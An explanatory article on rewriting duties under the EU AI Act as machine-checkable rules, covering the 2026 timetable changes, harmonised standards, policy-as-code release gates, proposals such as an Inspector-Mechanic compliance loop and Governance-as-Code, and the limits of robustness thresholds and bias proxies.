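# Encoding the EU AI Act: Machine-Checkable Approaches to AI Regulation

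## What the AI Act requires and what it means to encode a rule

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on the companies and public bodies that build AI systems or use them professionally, with heavier duties for riskier uses. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its heaviest requirements do not apply until December 2027 and August 2028. Meanwhile, researchers have tried to rewrite some of the duties in forms that software can check, roughly as a website checks that a new password is long enough. How fully a duty can be rewritten this way depends on what kind of duty it is and how much of its content is set out in the Act.

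Much of what the AI Act requires is set out in documents other than the Act itself, because of the legal tradition its drafters chose. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts the Act with the EU's other digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, and traces its design to product safety law. In that tradition, the legislator sets broad essential requirements, technical bodies write the detailed standards, and the manufacturer shows that the product conforms before selling it. The Act applies this method to AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants.

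### The categories and the roles

Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, counts nine of them, among them social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. (The legal text puts these in two separate points, so a count of ten is equally defensible.)

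The Act places the most extensive requirements on high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people remotely by their biometrics. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A provider may conclude that a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

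Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems that might mislead people about what they are dealing with. Chatbot providers must tell users they are talking to a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic output. Chapter V sets separate obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Most other AI systems are subject to almost no duties under the Act. The categories overlap, so a recruitment chatbot built on a general-purpose model can fall under three sets of rules, and software that gives each system a single label will get such cases wrong.

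Most duties fall on one of two roles. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and a bank that hires with it is a deployer. These roles can change. If the bank puts its own name on the software or substantially modifies it, the bank becomes the provider of that system in place of the original firm.

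For high-risk systems, the core technical requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. In one line each, the provider must:

- Article 9: run a risk-management process over the system's whole life;
- Article 10: use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, and look for bias in them;
- Article 11: draw up technical documentation, the file that describes the system and shows how it meets the requirements;
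- Article 12: build the system so that it records events automatically in logs;
- Article 13: give deployers instructions and enough information to interpret the output;
- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it and step in;
- Article 15: achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act also imposes duties on the organisations that provide and deploy high-risk systems. Providers must run a quality management system (Article 17), and deployers must, among other things, follow the instructions for use (Article 26). Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must also pass a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the requirements. For many systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside body.

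### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, in the resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the text from the Council of the EU (2026) dates the Council's decision to 29 June. The final act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. Secondary sources disagree about when the legislators adopted it. Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives 29 May 2026, which the official record does not support.

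The legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. In the amending act's recitals, they explained that technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The new dates are as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
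| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The added prohibitions; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

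When a high-risk system is already on the market on its start date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The Omnibus changed the Act's content as well as its dates. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or for quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. It moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Smaller companies may now file their technical documentation on a simplified form. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people well enough that some of the Act's requirements need not apply. Anyone encoding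 the high-risk rules is therefore working from a text whose scope has just changed and will change again before the rules apply.

### The norms beneath the Act

Several layers of more detailed norms sit under the Act, and their legal weight varies widely. Harmonised standards matter most. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose experts draft them. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, handles the AI standards. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

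That publication creates a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats a system that follows the standard as meeting the requirements the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since public authorities then have to disprove conformity. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the copy of the provision in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. For example, following a standard that covers only logging creates no presumption that a system meets the human oversight requirements.

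If suitable harmonised standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself under Article 41. Like harmonised standards, these can support a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament briefing states that only harmonised standards can give this presumption, which is right as a comparison with codes of practice, the briefing's subject at that point, but too broad as a general statement. Under the Omnibus's new rule for machinery, AI systems that comply with either harmonised standards or common specifications are presumed to meet the matching safety requirements.

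Guidelines and codes of practice have less legal weight. The Commission issues guidelines to explain how it interprets the law, but they do not bind the courts. It has issued them on the prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system, for instance. Codes of practice are voluntary commitments, which the Commission encourages companies and others to draw up for general-purpose models and for the labelling of synthetic content. The Omnibus's recitals describe the codes' legal effect as limited and rule out a presumption of conformity. To show compliance, a model provider may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but this does not reverse the burden of proof.

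The difference between the layers comes from procedure. A code or guideline may be more detailed than a standard and more useful to an engineer, but neither carries the presumption of conformity, because Article 40 reserves it for documents that have been requested, drafted, reviewed and cited in a particular sequence.

Very few standards have been through it either. The Commission first asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and also missed the extended deadline of August 2025 that the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025.

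The first standard to arrive was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for providers of AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. They announced its publication at the end of that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), as the first of a broader suite. The Official Journal published the standard's reference on 14 October 2026, and only this step can create a presumption of conformity.

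Even then, it is not entirely clear that the presumption can cover quality management, the subject of Article 17. That article is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, whereas Article 40(1) attaches the presumption for those systems to the requirements in Section 2, which includes Articles 9 to 15. The European Commission's standardisation request likewise describes the presumption as one for Articles 9 to 15. However, a sentence that the Omnibus added to Article 40(2) mentions a presumption for both sections, so the legislators seem to have assumed that Article 17 can have one.

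The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026, including those that would give Articles 9 to 15 their technical detail. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed providers to the code of practice instead.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, had asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. During the inquiry, the Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about its role in reviewing the standards and about how transparent and inclusive the drafting was. The standards matter for encoding because if a number ever defines "appropriate" accuracy for some class of system, it will probably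 come from one of them. Until they appear, an encoder has only the Act's general wording and whatever drafts are in circulation.

### What it means to encode a rule

In computing, a policy is a rule that software evaluates to allow, refuse or flag something. A bank's IT department, for example, might have a policy that no database may start without a backup. Policy as code is the practice of writing such policies in a programming or rule language, keeping them under version control so that every change has a date and an author, and running them automatically. Nobody at the bank then has to remember the backup rule, because a database without a backup will not start.

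Encoding a legal obligation means rewriting it in a formal language, where every expression has a fixed meaning. The encoder has to settle whatever the original sentence left open or flag it for a person to decide.

Machine-readable material is structured so that software can extract its content. Machine-checkable material also lets software return a verdict when given the facts. The Omnibus has examples of machine-readability. It lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation in a "machine-readable format", and it adds an annex of codes for classifying AI systems, such as AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification. A program can use these codes to sort systems, but not to determine whether a system is lawful.

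A toy rule shows what the step to a verdict involves. The Act obliges providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. The real provisions hold more than that. They call for a period "appropriate" to the system's purpose, with six months as the minimum, and they yield to other laws, notably on data protection. "Appropriate" is an open-textured term, one whose application to new cases the wording does not settle. With those parts stripped away, what remains looks like this:

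```
WHOM IT BINDS      x is the provider or the deployer of system s,
                   and x controls the logs of s

WHEN IT APPLIES    s is high-risk,
                   and today is on or after the start date for s

WHAT MUST HOLD     for every log record r of s:
                   r still exists, or
                   deletion date of r >= creation date of r + 6 months

FACTS TO SUPPLY    role of x; control of the logs;
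                   risk class of s; start date for s;
                   creation date and any deletion date of every r
```

Any encoded rule has these four parts, whatever the language. Suppose x sells CV-sorting software and controls its logs. The software falls under Annex III, so the rule applies from 2 December 2027. One log record dates from 10 January 2028, and x deletes it on 30 May. The rule binds x and is already in effect, but x kept the record for less than five months, so the program reports a breach.

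Suppose x deletes the record on 9 July instead. If the encoder wrote "six months" as 180 days, the period ended on 8 July and x passes. If the encoder wrote it as the same date six calendar months later, the period runs to 10 July and x fails. A lawyer would look up how EU law counts months, but the program applies whichever version the encoder typed, without flagging that the term needed interpreting.

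The line on when the rule applies can become outdated. A check written in spring 2026, using the start date as it then stood, would by autumn have been reporting breaches of a duty that did not yet bind anyone, because the date had been postponed. Version control helps if someone follows the Official Journal. The line also omits the exemption for older systems whose design has not changed significantly. Encoding the exemption requires knowing when the system first went on the market and whether any later change was significant, which is a matter of judgement.

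The toy rule already contains a judgement of that kind. The creation and deletion dates can come straight from a storage system, but the yes-or-no input "high-risk" depends on the annexes, the new definition of a safety component and perhaps the provider's own claim to the exemption from Annex III. Someone has to work through all of that and enter the answer, which the program accepts without checking.

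Facts can also be missing. If x has no record of its deletions, the encoding should return "unknown", but a careless one may find no violation and return a pass. A system that has never written a log passes the toy rule because it has no records that could fail. Catching it requires a separate rule, encoded from Article 12, with its own facts.

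## Why the Act drew researchers to machine-checkable rules

The toy rule for log retention covers one duty and one kind of record, but a firm that sells CV-sorting software has to meet all of Articles 9 to 15 at once and keep meeting them. For instance, it has to keep its technical documentation up to date and monitor how the product performs after sale. Such duties would be light for a toaster, which does not change after it leaves the factory. The CV sorter may get a new model every month, and each model can differ from the last in accuracy or in how it ranks women. The firm then has to establish again much of what it had established about the old version.

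The firm must also be able to prove that it complies. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, describe this as a duty of accountability, under which providers and deployers must act before an authority asks and produce that proof when it does. An authority that doubts a system can demand detailed documentation and even a copy of the code. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, argue that consistent enforcement depends on this documentation, along with testing and instructions for use. Automated checks are attractive because each run can leave a dated record of what the software tested and found.

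Supply chains make compliance harder to prove. The CV-sorting firm may build on another company's language model and train it further on data from a third, so other companies hold some of the facts it needs. A policy brief, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), reports difficulties in getting compliance information for high-risk systems, particularly with open-source models. If suppliers published that information in a machine-readable form, it could accompany the model, though someone would still have to check whether it was true.

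### The argument that people cannot keep up

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) makes the boldest case for automation. Marino and Lane expect manual compliance to be expensive, but their main argument doesn't depend on cost. AI systems now routinely contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and their training sets are too large for anyone to read. They also change constantly, through frequent software releases and sometimes through continual learning, in which a system updates itself from data it receives in use. By the time human assessors finish, or developers fix the problems they found, the system has probably changed. Marino and Lane conclude that algorithms running throughout a system's life are the only realistic way to comply.

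This argument is strong for a system that learns in production and much weaker for one that its provider updates twice a year. Marino and Lane do not measure how long manual assessments take or how often high-risk systems change.

The Act also allows more change without reassessment than their argument implies. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The duties to log, monitor and maintain accuracy continue between assessments, which is a good reason to automate the monitoring but not enough to show that human assessors have no workable role.

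### The Inspector and the Mechanic

Marino and Lane divide the work between two algorithms. The Inspector checks information about an AI system for violations, and the Mechanic tries to repair them by editing the system's data, code, model or documentation. The two alternate until the Inspector finds no violations. If they get stuck, an overarching program should detect this and perhaps pause the AI system.

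Suppose the Inspector finds too many errors in the CV sorter's training data. A bare verdict of "non-compliant" or a single score would be useless to the Mechanic. The Inspector has to identify the dataset and the provision of Article 10 that it violates, so that the Mechanic can correct the data and retrain the model. Marino and Lane set out the properties that each algorithm needs:

| Algorithm | Property | What it demands |
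|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Comprehensive input | Every fact that bears on compliance, including intended use |
| Inspector | Concurrent input | The system's present state, including logs and cyberattacks |
| Inspector | Attestable input | A way to verify what untrusted suppliers report |
| Inspector | Mechanic-enabling output | Enough detail for the repair to begin |
| Inspector | Accuracy, precision and recall | Correct verdicts, with very few undeserved passes and few false alarms |
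| Inspector | Low latency | A verdict before the system changes again |
| Mechanic | Inspector-enabled | The ability to finish the job from the diagnosis it receives |
| Mechanic | Exhaustive tools | A repair for every possible violation |
| Mechanic | Trade-off-navigating | Limits on what a repair may cost in money or performance |
| Mechanic | Effective | A high success rate, with few repeated attempts |
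| Mechanic | Deployable output | A repaired system that can go live automatically |

They rank undeserved passes as the worst error, because the Mechanic does nothing after a pass and the harm may follow. They are open to almost any internal method for the Inspector, including language models, hand-written rules and software tests like those in the Governance-as-Code proposal.

Nobody has built the system in this blueprint, and some of its parts do not exist yet either. Verifying a supplier's claims about training data without seeing the data is an open research problem, and Marino and Lane expect that some of the Mechanic's tools have yet to be invented. Existing Inspectors examine either text, such as technical documentation, or models and datasets, and nobody has yet combined the two kinds of inspection.

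The demand for automatic deployment is also hard to reconcile with the Act. If the Mechanic retrains a model to fix a violation, the retraining may count as a substantial modification, and the provider would then need a new conformity assessment before deploying the repaired system. The provider could avoid this by documenting the possible repairs in advance, but that is hard to do for a tool meant to fix any problem.

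To measure progress, Marino and Lane propose a benchmark of "snapshots", each capturing a whole AI system at one moment, with its data, model weights, code, documentation and logs. Human experts would label the violations. Existing benchmarks, including AIReg-Bench, test only language models in the Inspector's role. But scoring a Mechanic on the new benchmark would require an Inspector already known to be reliable, which is one of the things the research is meant to produce. Human experts could judge the complete loop instead, but this would require the slow manual work that Marino and Lane hope to replace.

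The scheme assumes that compliance questions have correct answers that algorithms can find. Marino and Lane concede that real grey areas would threaten its value and viability. They treat such areas as a possibility to monitor, although even the Act's rule on keeping logs contains the vague word "appropriate".

### The argument from weak enforcement

The legal scholars Micklitz and Sartor begin with the authorities that enforce the Act. The Act relies on providers to assess themselves beforehand and on public bodies to catch what goes wrong afterwards. Micklitz and Sartor think this division reflects wishful thinking more than experience with product safety law. National authorities are understaffed and often lack technical expertise, their resources vary enormously between countries, and they disagree about how serious a risk must be before they act. Each member state also divides the work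 among market surveillance, data protection, competition and other bodies.

The evidence for fragmentation is good. Lewis and colleagues counted ten agencies and departments in Ireland that supervise the product laws listed in Annex I, plus nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. The evidence for weak capacity is more limited. Micklitz and Sartor admit that little empirical knowledge is available, and they cite research from the early 1990s on disagreements over risk. The claim that capacity is weak is plausible, but they do not quantify the staff shortage or show how much of it software could make up for.

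Some researchers want authorities to have their own tools so that they do not depend on the companies they supervise. Language models could search technical documentation and draft questions, under careful human control. Statistical tools could test a system's accuracy or look for bias. Sharing such tools across the EU might also narrow the gap between rich and poor authorities.

Micklitz and Sartor propose using symbolic representation to reach the legal verdict itself, but only for some criteria. This means writing the norms as explicit rules, defining their concepts in an ontology (a structured set of definitions), and using a reasoning program to apply the rules to new cases. Their examples are breaches of quantitative benchmarks for fairness or accuracy, some cases of unlawful collection of personal data, and some failures to meet documentation requirements. A hybrid system could also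 use machine learning to extract the facts from documents and symbolic rules to determine what follows from them.

The fairness and accuracy examples depend on a benchmark that the Act does not set, and the harmonised standards that might set one are unfinished. Micklitz and Sartor regard any statistical measure of fairness, even one with a set benchmark, as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a contested idea. Different fairness measures can give incompatible results for the same system. So they make a narrower proposal than Marino and Lane, in which software would detect certain breaches and support human experts on the rest.

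### What the cost figures cover

Cost is the other common argument for automation. Marino and Lane cite an estimate that the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some systems. A third figure in circulation is €7,500 per assessment. The 17% and the €7,500 go back to one piece of research for the European Commission, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They took a notional AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the price of meeting five requirements:

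| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of €170,000. It applies to a company that does none of this already, but most firms check that their products work before selling them. Allowing for normal business practice and for learning over time, Renda and colleagues expected costs in 2025 to be about 36% lower, which brings the share down to roughly 11%. But they left out the cost of external lawyers and consultants. They also priced the requirements in a 2020 Commission white paper, years before legislators settled the Act's final text. The 17% is not the Commission's own figure either. Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that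 the Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its impact assessment.

The €7,500 is the top of a €3,000 to €7,500 range for a single step, in which an outside body spends one to two and a half days reading one product's documentation at €400 an hour. Writing that documentation would cost the provider another €10,000 to €30,000. Providers that assess themselves would not pay the outside body's fee.

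Setting up a quality management system costs far more. For a company without one, Renda and colleagues estimate a one-off cost of €193,000 to €330,000, including the assessment of one product, plus €71,400 a year. These estimates came largely from interviews with one health software specialist at Philips, who was thinking of a medical device firm with 100 employees. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey judged them the most realistic.

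Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gave the €400,000 figure as the most that a typical smaller firm would pay to deploy a high-risk system. The figure seems to add the upper set-up cost to the annual one, as CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by researchers behind the original study, also suggested. The CEPS paper objected too that the €31 billion estimate appeared to apply the 17% to all AI investment, although the original study had assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving quality management out of their own assessment on the grounds that most AI companies already had quality management systems.

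*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a newer and even higher estimate of about €200,000 or more a year for smaller companies to implement the harmonised standards.

Compliance will cost money, and it could cost a small firm without a quality management system a lot. But none of these figures measures how much automation would save. More than a third of the €29,277 pays for making the system robust and accurate, which a program that checks accuracy does not do. Marino and Lane treat lower cost as a hypothesis that their benchmark might help test.

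### What existed before the Act

Software applied rules of this general kind long before 2021. Access-control languages are the oldest relevant example. In XACML, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2003, a hospital can write a policy that nurses may read the records of patients on their own ward. When a nurse requests a record, the software compares the request with the policy and permits or refuses it.

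Governments have taken a similar approach, called "rules as code", in which they publish legal rules as software alongside the text. France's OpenFisca, begun in 2011, calculates taxes and benefits, and in 2018 officials in New Zealand experimented with drafting legislation and code together. Work on data protection law brought the approach closer to AI. Researchers in SPECIAL, an EU-funded project, encoded people's consent so that a program could check whether it covered a planned use of their data.

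Claudette, which Micklitz and Sartor present as a model for the AI Act, is a machine-learning system trained on experts' classifications to detect unfair clauses in consumer contracts and privacy policies. It analyses only the wording, so it cannot determine whether a company follows its privacy policy. Supervisors of AI systems have to check whether a company's practice matches its documents, and the technical documentation they start from is not public.

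The new difficulty is therefore in establishing the facts, not in writing the rules or the software that applies them. A nurse's ward or a taxpayer's income is usually already in a database, whereas the accuracy of a CV sorter has to be measured by experiment and varies with the test data. The Act also extends product safety law to fundamental rights, as Lewis and colleagues stress, and engineers have much less practice in testing for discrimination than for electrical faults. Language models are the main new tool, because they can extract facts from long documents that earlier programs could not use.

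### How far the literature had got by November 2026

The best recent survey of the engineering work, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), covers a wider subject than the Act. It reviews studies that put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in working machine-learning systems. From 2,590 database records and further searches, it selected 44 studies. The field has no clear boundary, and when two reviewers independently decided which full texts to include, their agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They settled the conflicts by discussion, but another team might well have chosen different studies.

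Policy as code is common among them. Typically, a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent runs checks at a release gate, which a new model must pass before it goes into use. Butt and colleagues propose a gate that blocks release unless the required evidence is present and satisfies the policies. In Eraganeni's design, a high-risk model needs a fairness evaluation and human approval, while a low-risk one gets a lighter check.

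These designs resemble parts of Marino and Lane's Inspector, but none implements the complete loop. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing mechanisms rarely connect what happens in a running system with its history, the people responsible and the compliance evidence. Many of the studies offer architectures or prototypes, but fewer test them over long periods in production.

They also describe a "policy-to-code gap". Many of the projects still depend on a person to read a broad principle and turn it into a rule or threshold. People interpret the same principle differently, and the rules become outdated when the law or the model changes.

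Everyday practice is further behind. Foalem and colleagues, whose study is included in the review, examined 85 open-source projects that already used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged ordinary technical data, such as training metrics, and rarely logged fairness or privacy measures. A release check that required those measures would usually have no data to evaluate.

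## The case for turning obligations into software tests

Developers would record fairness measures if their software blocked the release of any model without them. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose release tests of this kind for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They argue that vague duties end up with numbers anyway. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps working properly when its input is faulty or hostile. An auditor who approves a CV sorter under that article has accepted some failure rate, even if nobody writes it down. Paul and Nandy want the provider to declare the figure, justify it and have software check every release against it.

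When a provider declares a figure, an authority that considers 85% too low can challenge it, which is hard to do when the standard exists only in an auditor's head. Two offices of the same company will also get the same verdict on the same system, whereas two human auditors might disagree. Once a harmonised standard sets a value, the provider can change one line and run the tests again. Who may legitimately choose the number until then is a separate dispute.

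Running the tests on every release matters as much as declaring the number. Paul and Nandy describe a chatbot that answers questions by looking up passages in a store of documents. Three weeks after the conformity assessment, its developers rebuild the index, and the share of answers with invented facts rises from 4% to 9%. The model has not changed, so the rebuild probably does not count as a substantial modification that would require a new assessment. A quarterly audit could miss the problem for weeks, but a test after each rebuild would catch it the same day. The developers could see that the system had got worse without first settling what "appropriate" means.

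### How a policy engine reaches a decision

Paul and Nandy write their criteria for Open Policy Agent, a free, general-purpose policy engine. According to its documentation, the engine only makes decisions, and other software carries them out. Suppose the CV-sorting firm releases new versions through a pipeline, an automated series of steps that builds, tests and installs software. At the release step, the pipeline sends the engine facts such as the latest test results. The engine checks them against the rules and returns a decision, and the pipeline continues or stops accordingly.

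Authors write the rules in a language called Rego. In plain pseudocode, a rule against insufficiently robust releases looks like this:

```
FACTS SENT IN    pass_rate, threshold, floor

DEFAULT          release_allowed is false

RULE             release_allowed is true if
                     pass_rate >= threshold
                     and threshold >= floor
```

A Rego rule succeeds only if all its conditions hold. Two rules with the same name express "or", so the result is true if either rule succeeds. With a threshold of 0.89, a floor of 0.85 and a pass rate of 0.77, the first condition fails, the default result stands and the pipeline stops the release.

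A comparison in Rego can be true, false or undefined. It is undefined if, for example, the robustness test crashed and the pipeline sent no pass rate. This does no harm in the rule above, because the default is false and only a successful comparison can change it. But many authors instead write rules that list violations and allow the release if the list is empty. The documentation's worked example, about servers with insecure connections, has this form. A rule that records a violation when the pass rate is below the threshold records nothing when the pass rate is missing, so the release goes ahead. The toy rule on log retention had the same weakness. An author who anticipates the problem can fix it by making a missing value a violation in its own right.

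Policy-as-code tools are mature, though mostly outside AI. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) examined 399 projects that used them. Open Policy Agent accounted for 62% of the policy files and appeared in 29% of the projects. A typical rule requires every rented server to carry a label for auditing and cost tracking. Only about 1% of the projects were for running machine-learning systems. Checking that a server has a label is much easier than checking that a chatbot is robust, so this track record is stronger evidence for the tools themselves than for using them to check legal obligations.

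### Forty-three criteria at three points

Governance-as-Code has 43 criteria, each of which a system passes or fails. Paul and Nandy group them into six modules and run them before deployment, at the release gate for a new version, and while the system is in use.

| Module | Criteria | Articles | When it runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | Before deployment | The base model's supplier has published a summary of its training data |
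| Risk Registry | 8 | 9 | Before deployment | A change in the document store has led to a new risk assessment |
| Robustness Testing | 9 | 15 | Deployment gate | The system resists enough simulated attacks |
| Output Monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | Deployment gate | Answers do not depend on the user's demographics |
| Oversight Hooks | 7 | 14 | In use | Irreversible actions wait for human approval |
| Audit Logging | 7 | 12 | In use | Nobody can alter log entries unnoticed |

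Each run leaves a record that lists the article, the result and any threshold used. The three points are less strictly divided than they appear in the table, because some signals in the Risk Registry, such as a shift in the system's answers over the past 24 hours, can only come from a system already running.

The Data Lineage module reflects a careful reading of the law. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's language model cannot document the trillions of words that went into that model, and the Act does not oblige it to. Article 53 requires the model's provider to publish a summary of the training content. The module therefore checks for that summary and requires detailed records only for what the firm controls, which is the data for its own further training and the documents the chatbot retrieves. (Paul and Nandy call such a firm a deployer, but if it sells the chatbot under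 its own name, it is the chatbot's provider.) The criterion tests whether the summary exists and is machine-readable, but not whether it is accurate.

The Risk Registry is meant to detect changes such as the rebuilt index. It monitors five kinds of change, covering the system's outputs, document store and prompt templates, small add-ons to the model, and the model's abilities. The mildest signals trigger new robustness tests within four hours, and more serious ones also trigger a human review within 48 hours. A newly discovered ability requires a full reassessment. These requirements go further than Article 43, so a firm that ignored the registry might break its own policy without breaking the law.

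The software detects changed documents by comparing a hash of each document, a short fingerprint computed from its content, with the hash from the last assessment. This test takes little computation and is almost never wrong, but it flags harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A firm that updates its documents every day will get an alarm every day. Nirujan and colleagues write that when alarms are frequent and give little guidance on what to do, staff tend to stop trusting them, and some teams switch the monitoring off.

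### From "appropriate" to a number

For robustness, Paul and Nandy compute the threshold from three declared inputs:

```
threshold = max(floor, documented baseline - tolerated loss)
```

The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far the system may fall below the baseline. The floor is a minimum for the field, which the provider takes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

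Suppose the CV-sorting firm documented that its system resists 92% of simulated attacks, the tolerated loss is 3 percentage points, and the floor for its field is 85%. Subtracting the tolerated loss from the 92% baseline gives 89%, which is above the floor, so the threshold is 89%. If the latest version resists only 77% of the attacks, it fails by 12 points. Everyone can see where the threshold came from, and a critic can challenge the floor or the tolerated loss separately.

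The formula also lets a firm pass more easily by documenting a lower score. Had the firm documented 0.88, the threshold would have been 0.85, and a later version that scored 0.86 would pass, though it fails with the baseline of 0.92. Keeping that baseline but declaring a tolerated loss of 7 points would also set the threshold at 0.85. The floor limits how much a firm can gain this way. The version that scored 0.77 fails whatever the firm declares, but without a floor, a firm that documented 0.80 could release it.

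Routine updates can also weaken the test. If a firm updates its technical documentation with the latest result after every release, its baseline could fall from 0.92 to 0.89, then to 0.86, and then to the floor, with every release passing the test. Keeping the original baseline until someone approves a new one would prevent this, but the formula does not require it.

Commercial pressure works in the other direction, because customers can see a low accuracy figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. That requirement covers accuracy, however, and a buyer may never see the robustness baseline in the technical documentation.

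Much therefore depends on the minimum pass rate, and good minimums are scarce. A pass rate means little apart from the attacks used to measure it, so a minimum from a general benchmark cannot simply be applied to attacks that a firm has assembled itself. The legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks to address this problem. Until they exist, the firm being tested influences all three inputs as well as the choice of attacks.

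*Article 15*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, sensibly separates evidence that calls for a yes or no, such as whether robustness test reports exist, from matters that need an assessment in context, such as whether the thresholds suit the system's intended use. Governance-as-Code automates the comparison with a threshold and records the reasons for choosing that threshold, but a person still has to decide whether the reasons are good.

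### Eight measures of biased framing

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases. For a CV sorter, providers can compare how often men and women reach the shortlist. A chatbot's answers have no such outcome to count, and their bias may lie in tone or emphasis. Paul and Nandy replace "biased framing" with eight proxies that software can compute for every answer: how positive the advice is, the balance between words of caution and words of opportunity, the rate of hedging words, the number of direct instructions, the reading level, the number of claims per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the frequency of disclaimers or refusals, and the number of explicit figures.

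The software sends the chatbot many pairs of messages that differ only in the user's age, income, nationality or implied gender, changing one of these at a time. For example, two users might ask the same question about refinancing a loan, with one mentioning being 30 and the other 68. For each of the eight measures, a statistical test assesses whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain, with a correction for running eight tests at once. The chatbot passes only if none of the differences is statistically significant.

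This procedure turns a vague worry into a repeatable experiment, which improves on a sentence in a policy document, but its pass mark has problems. Real differences are harder to detect with fewer questions, so a firm that sends 20 passes more easily than one that sends 500. With a very large number of questions, even trivial differences become statistically significant and fail the system. Paul and Nandy report the size of each difference but don't use it in their pass criterion. And if a firm ran the eight tests separately for each of the four attributes at the usual 5% level, a perfectly even-handed chatbot could fail up to about a fifth of the time.

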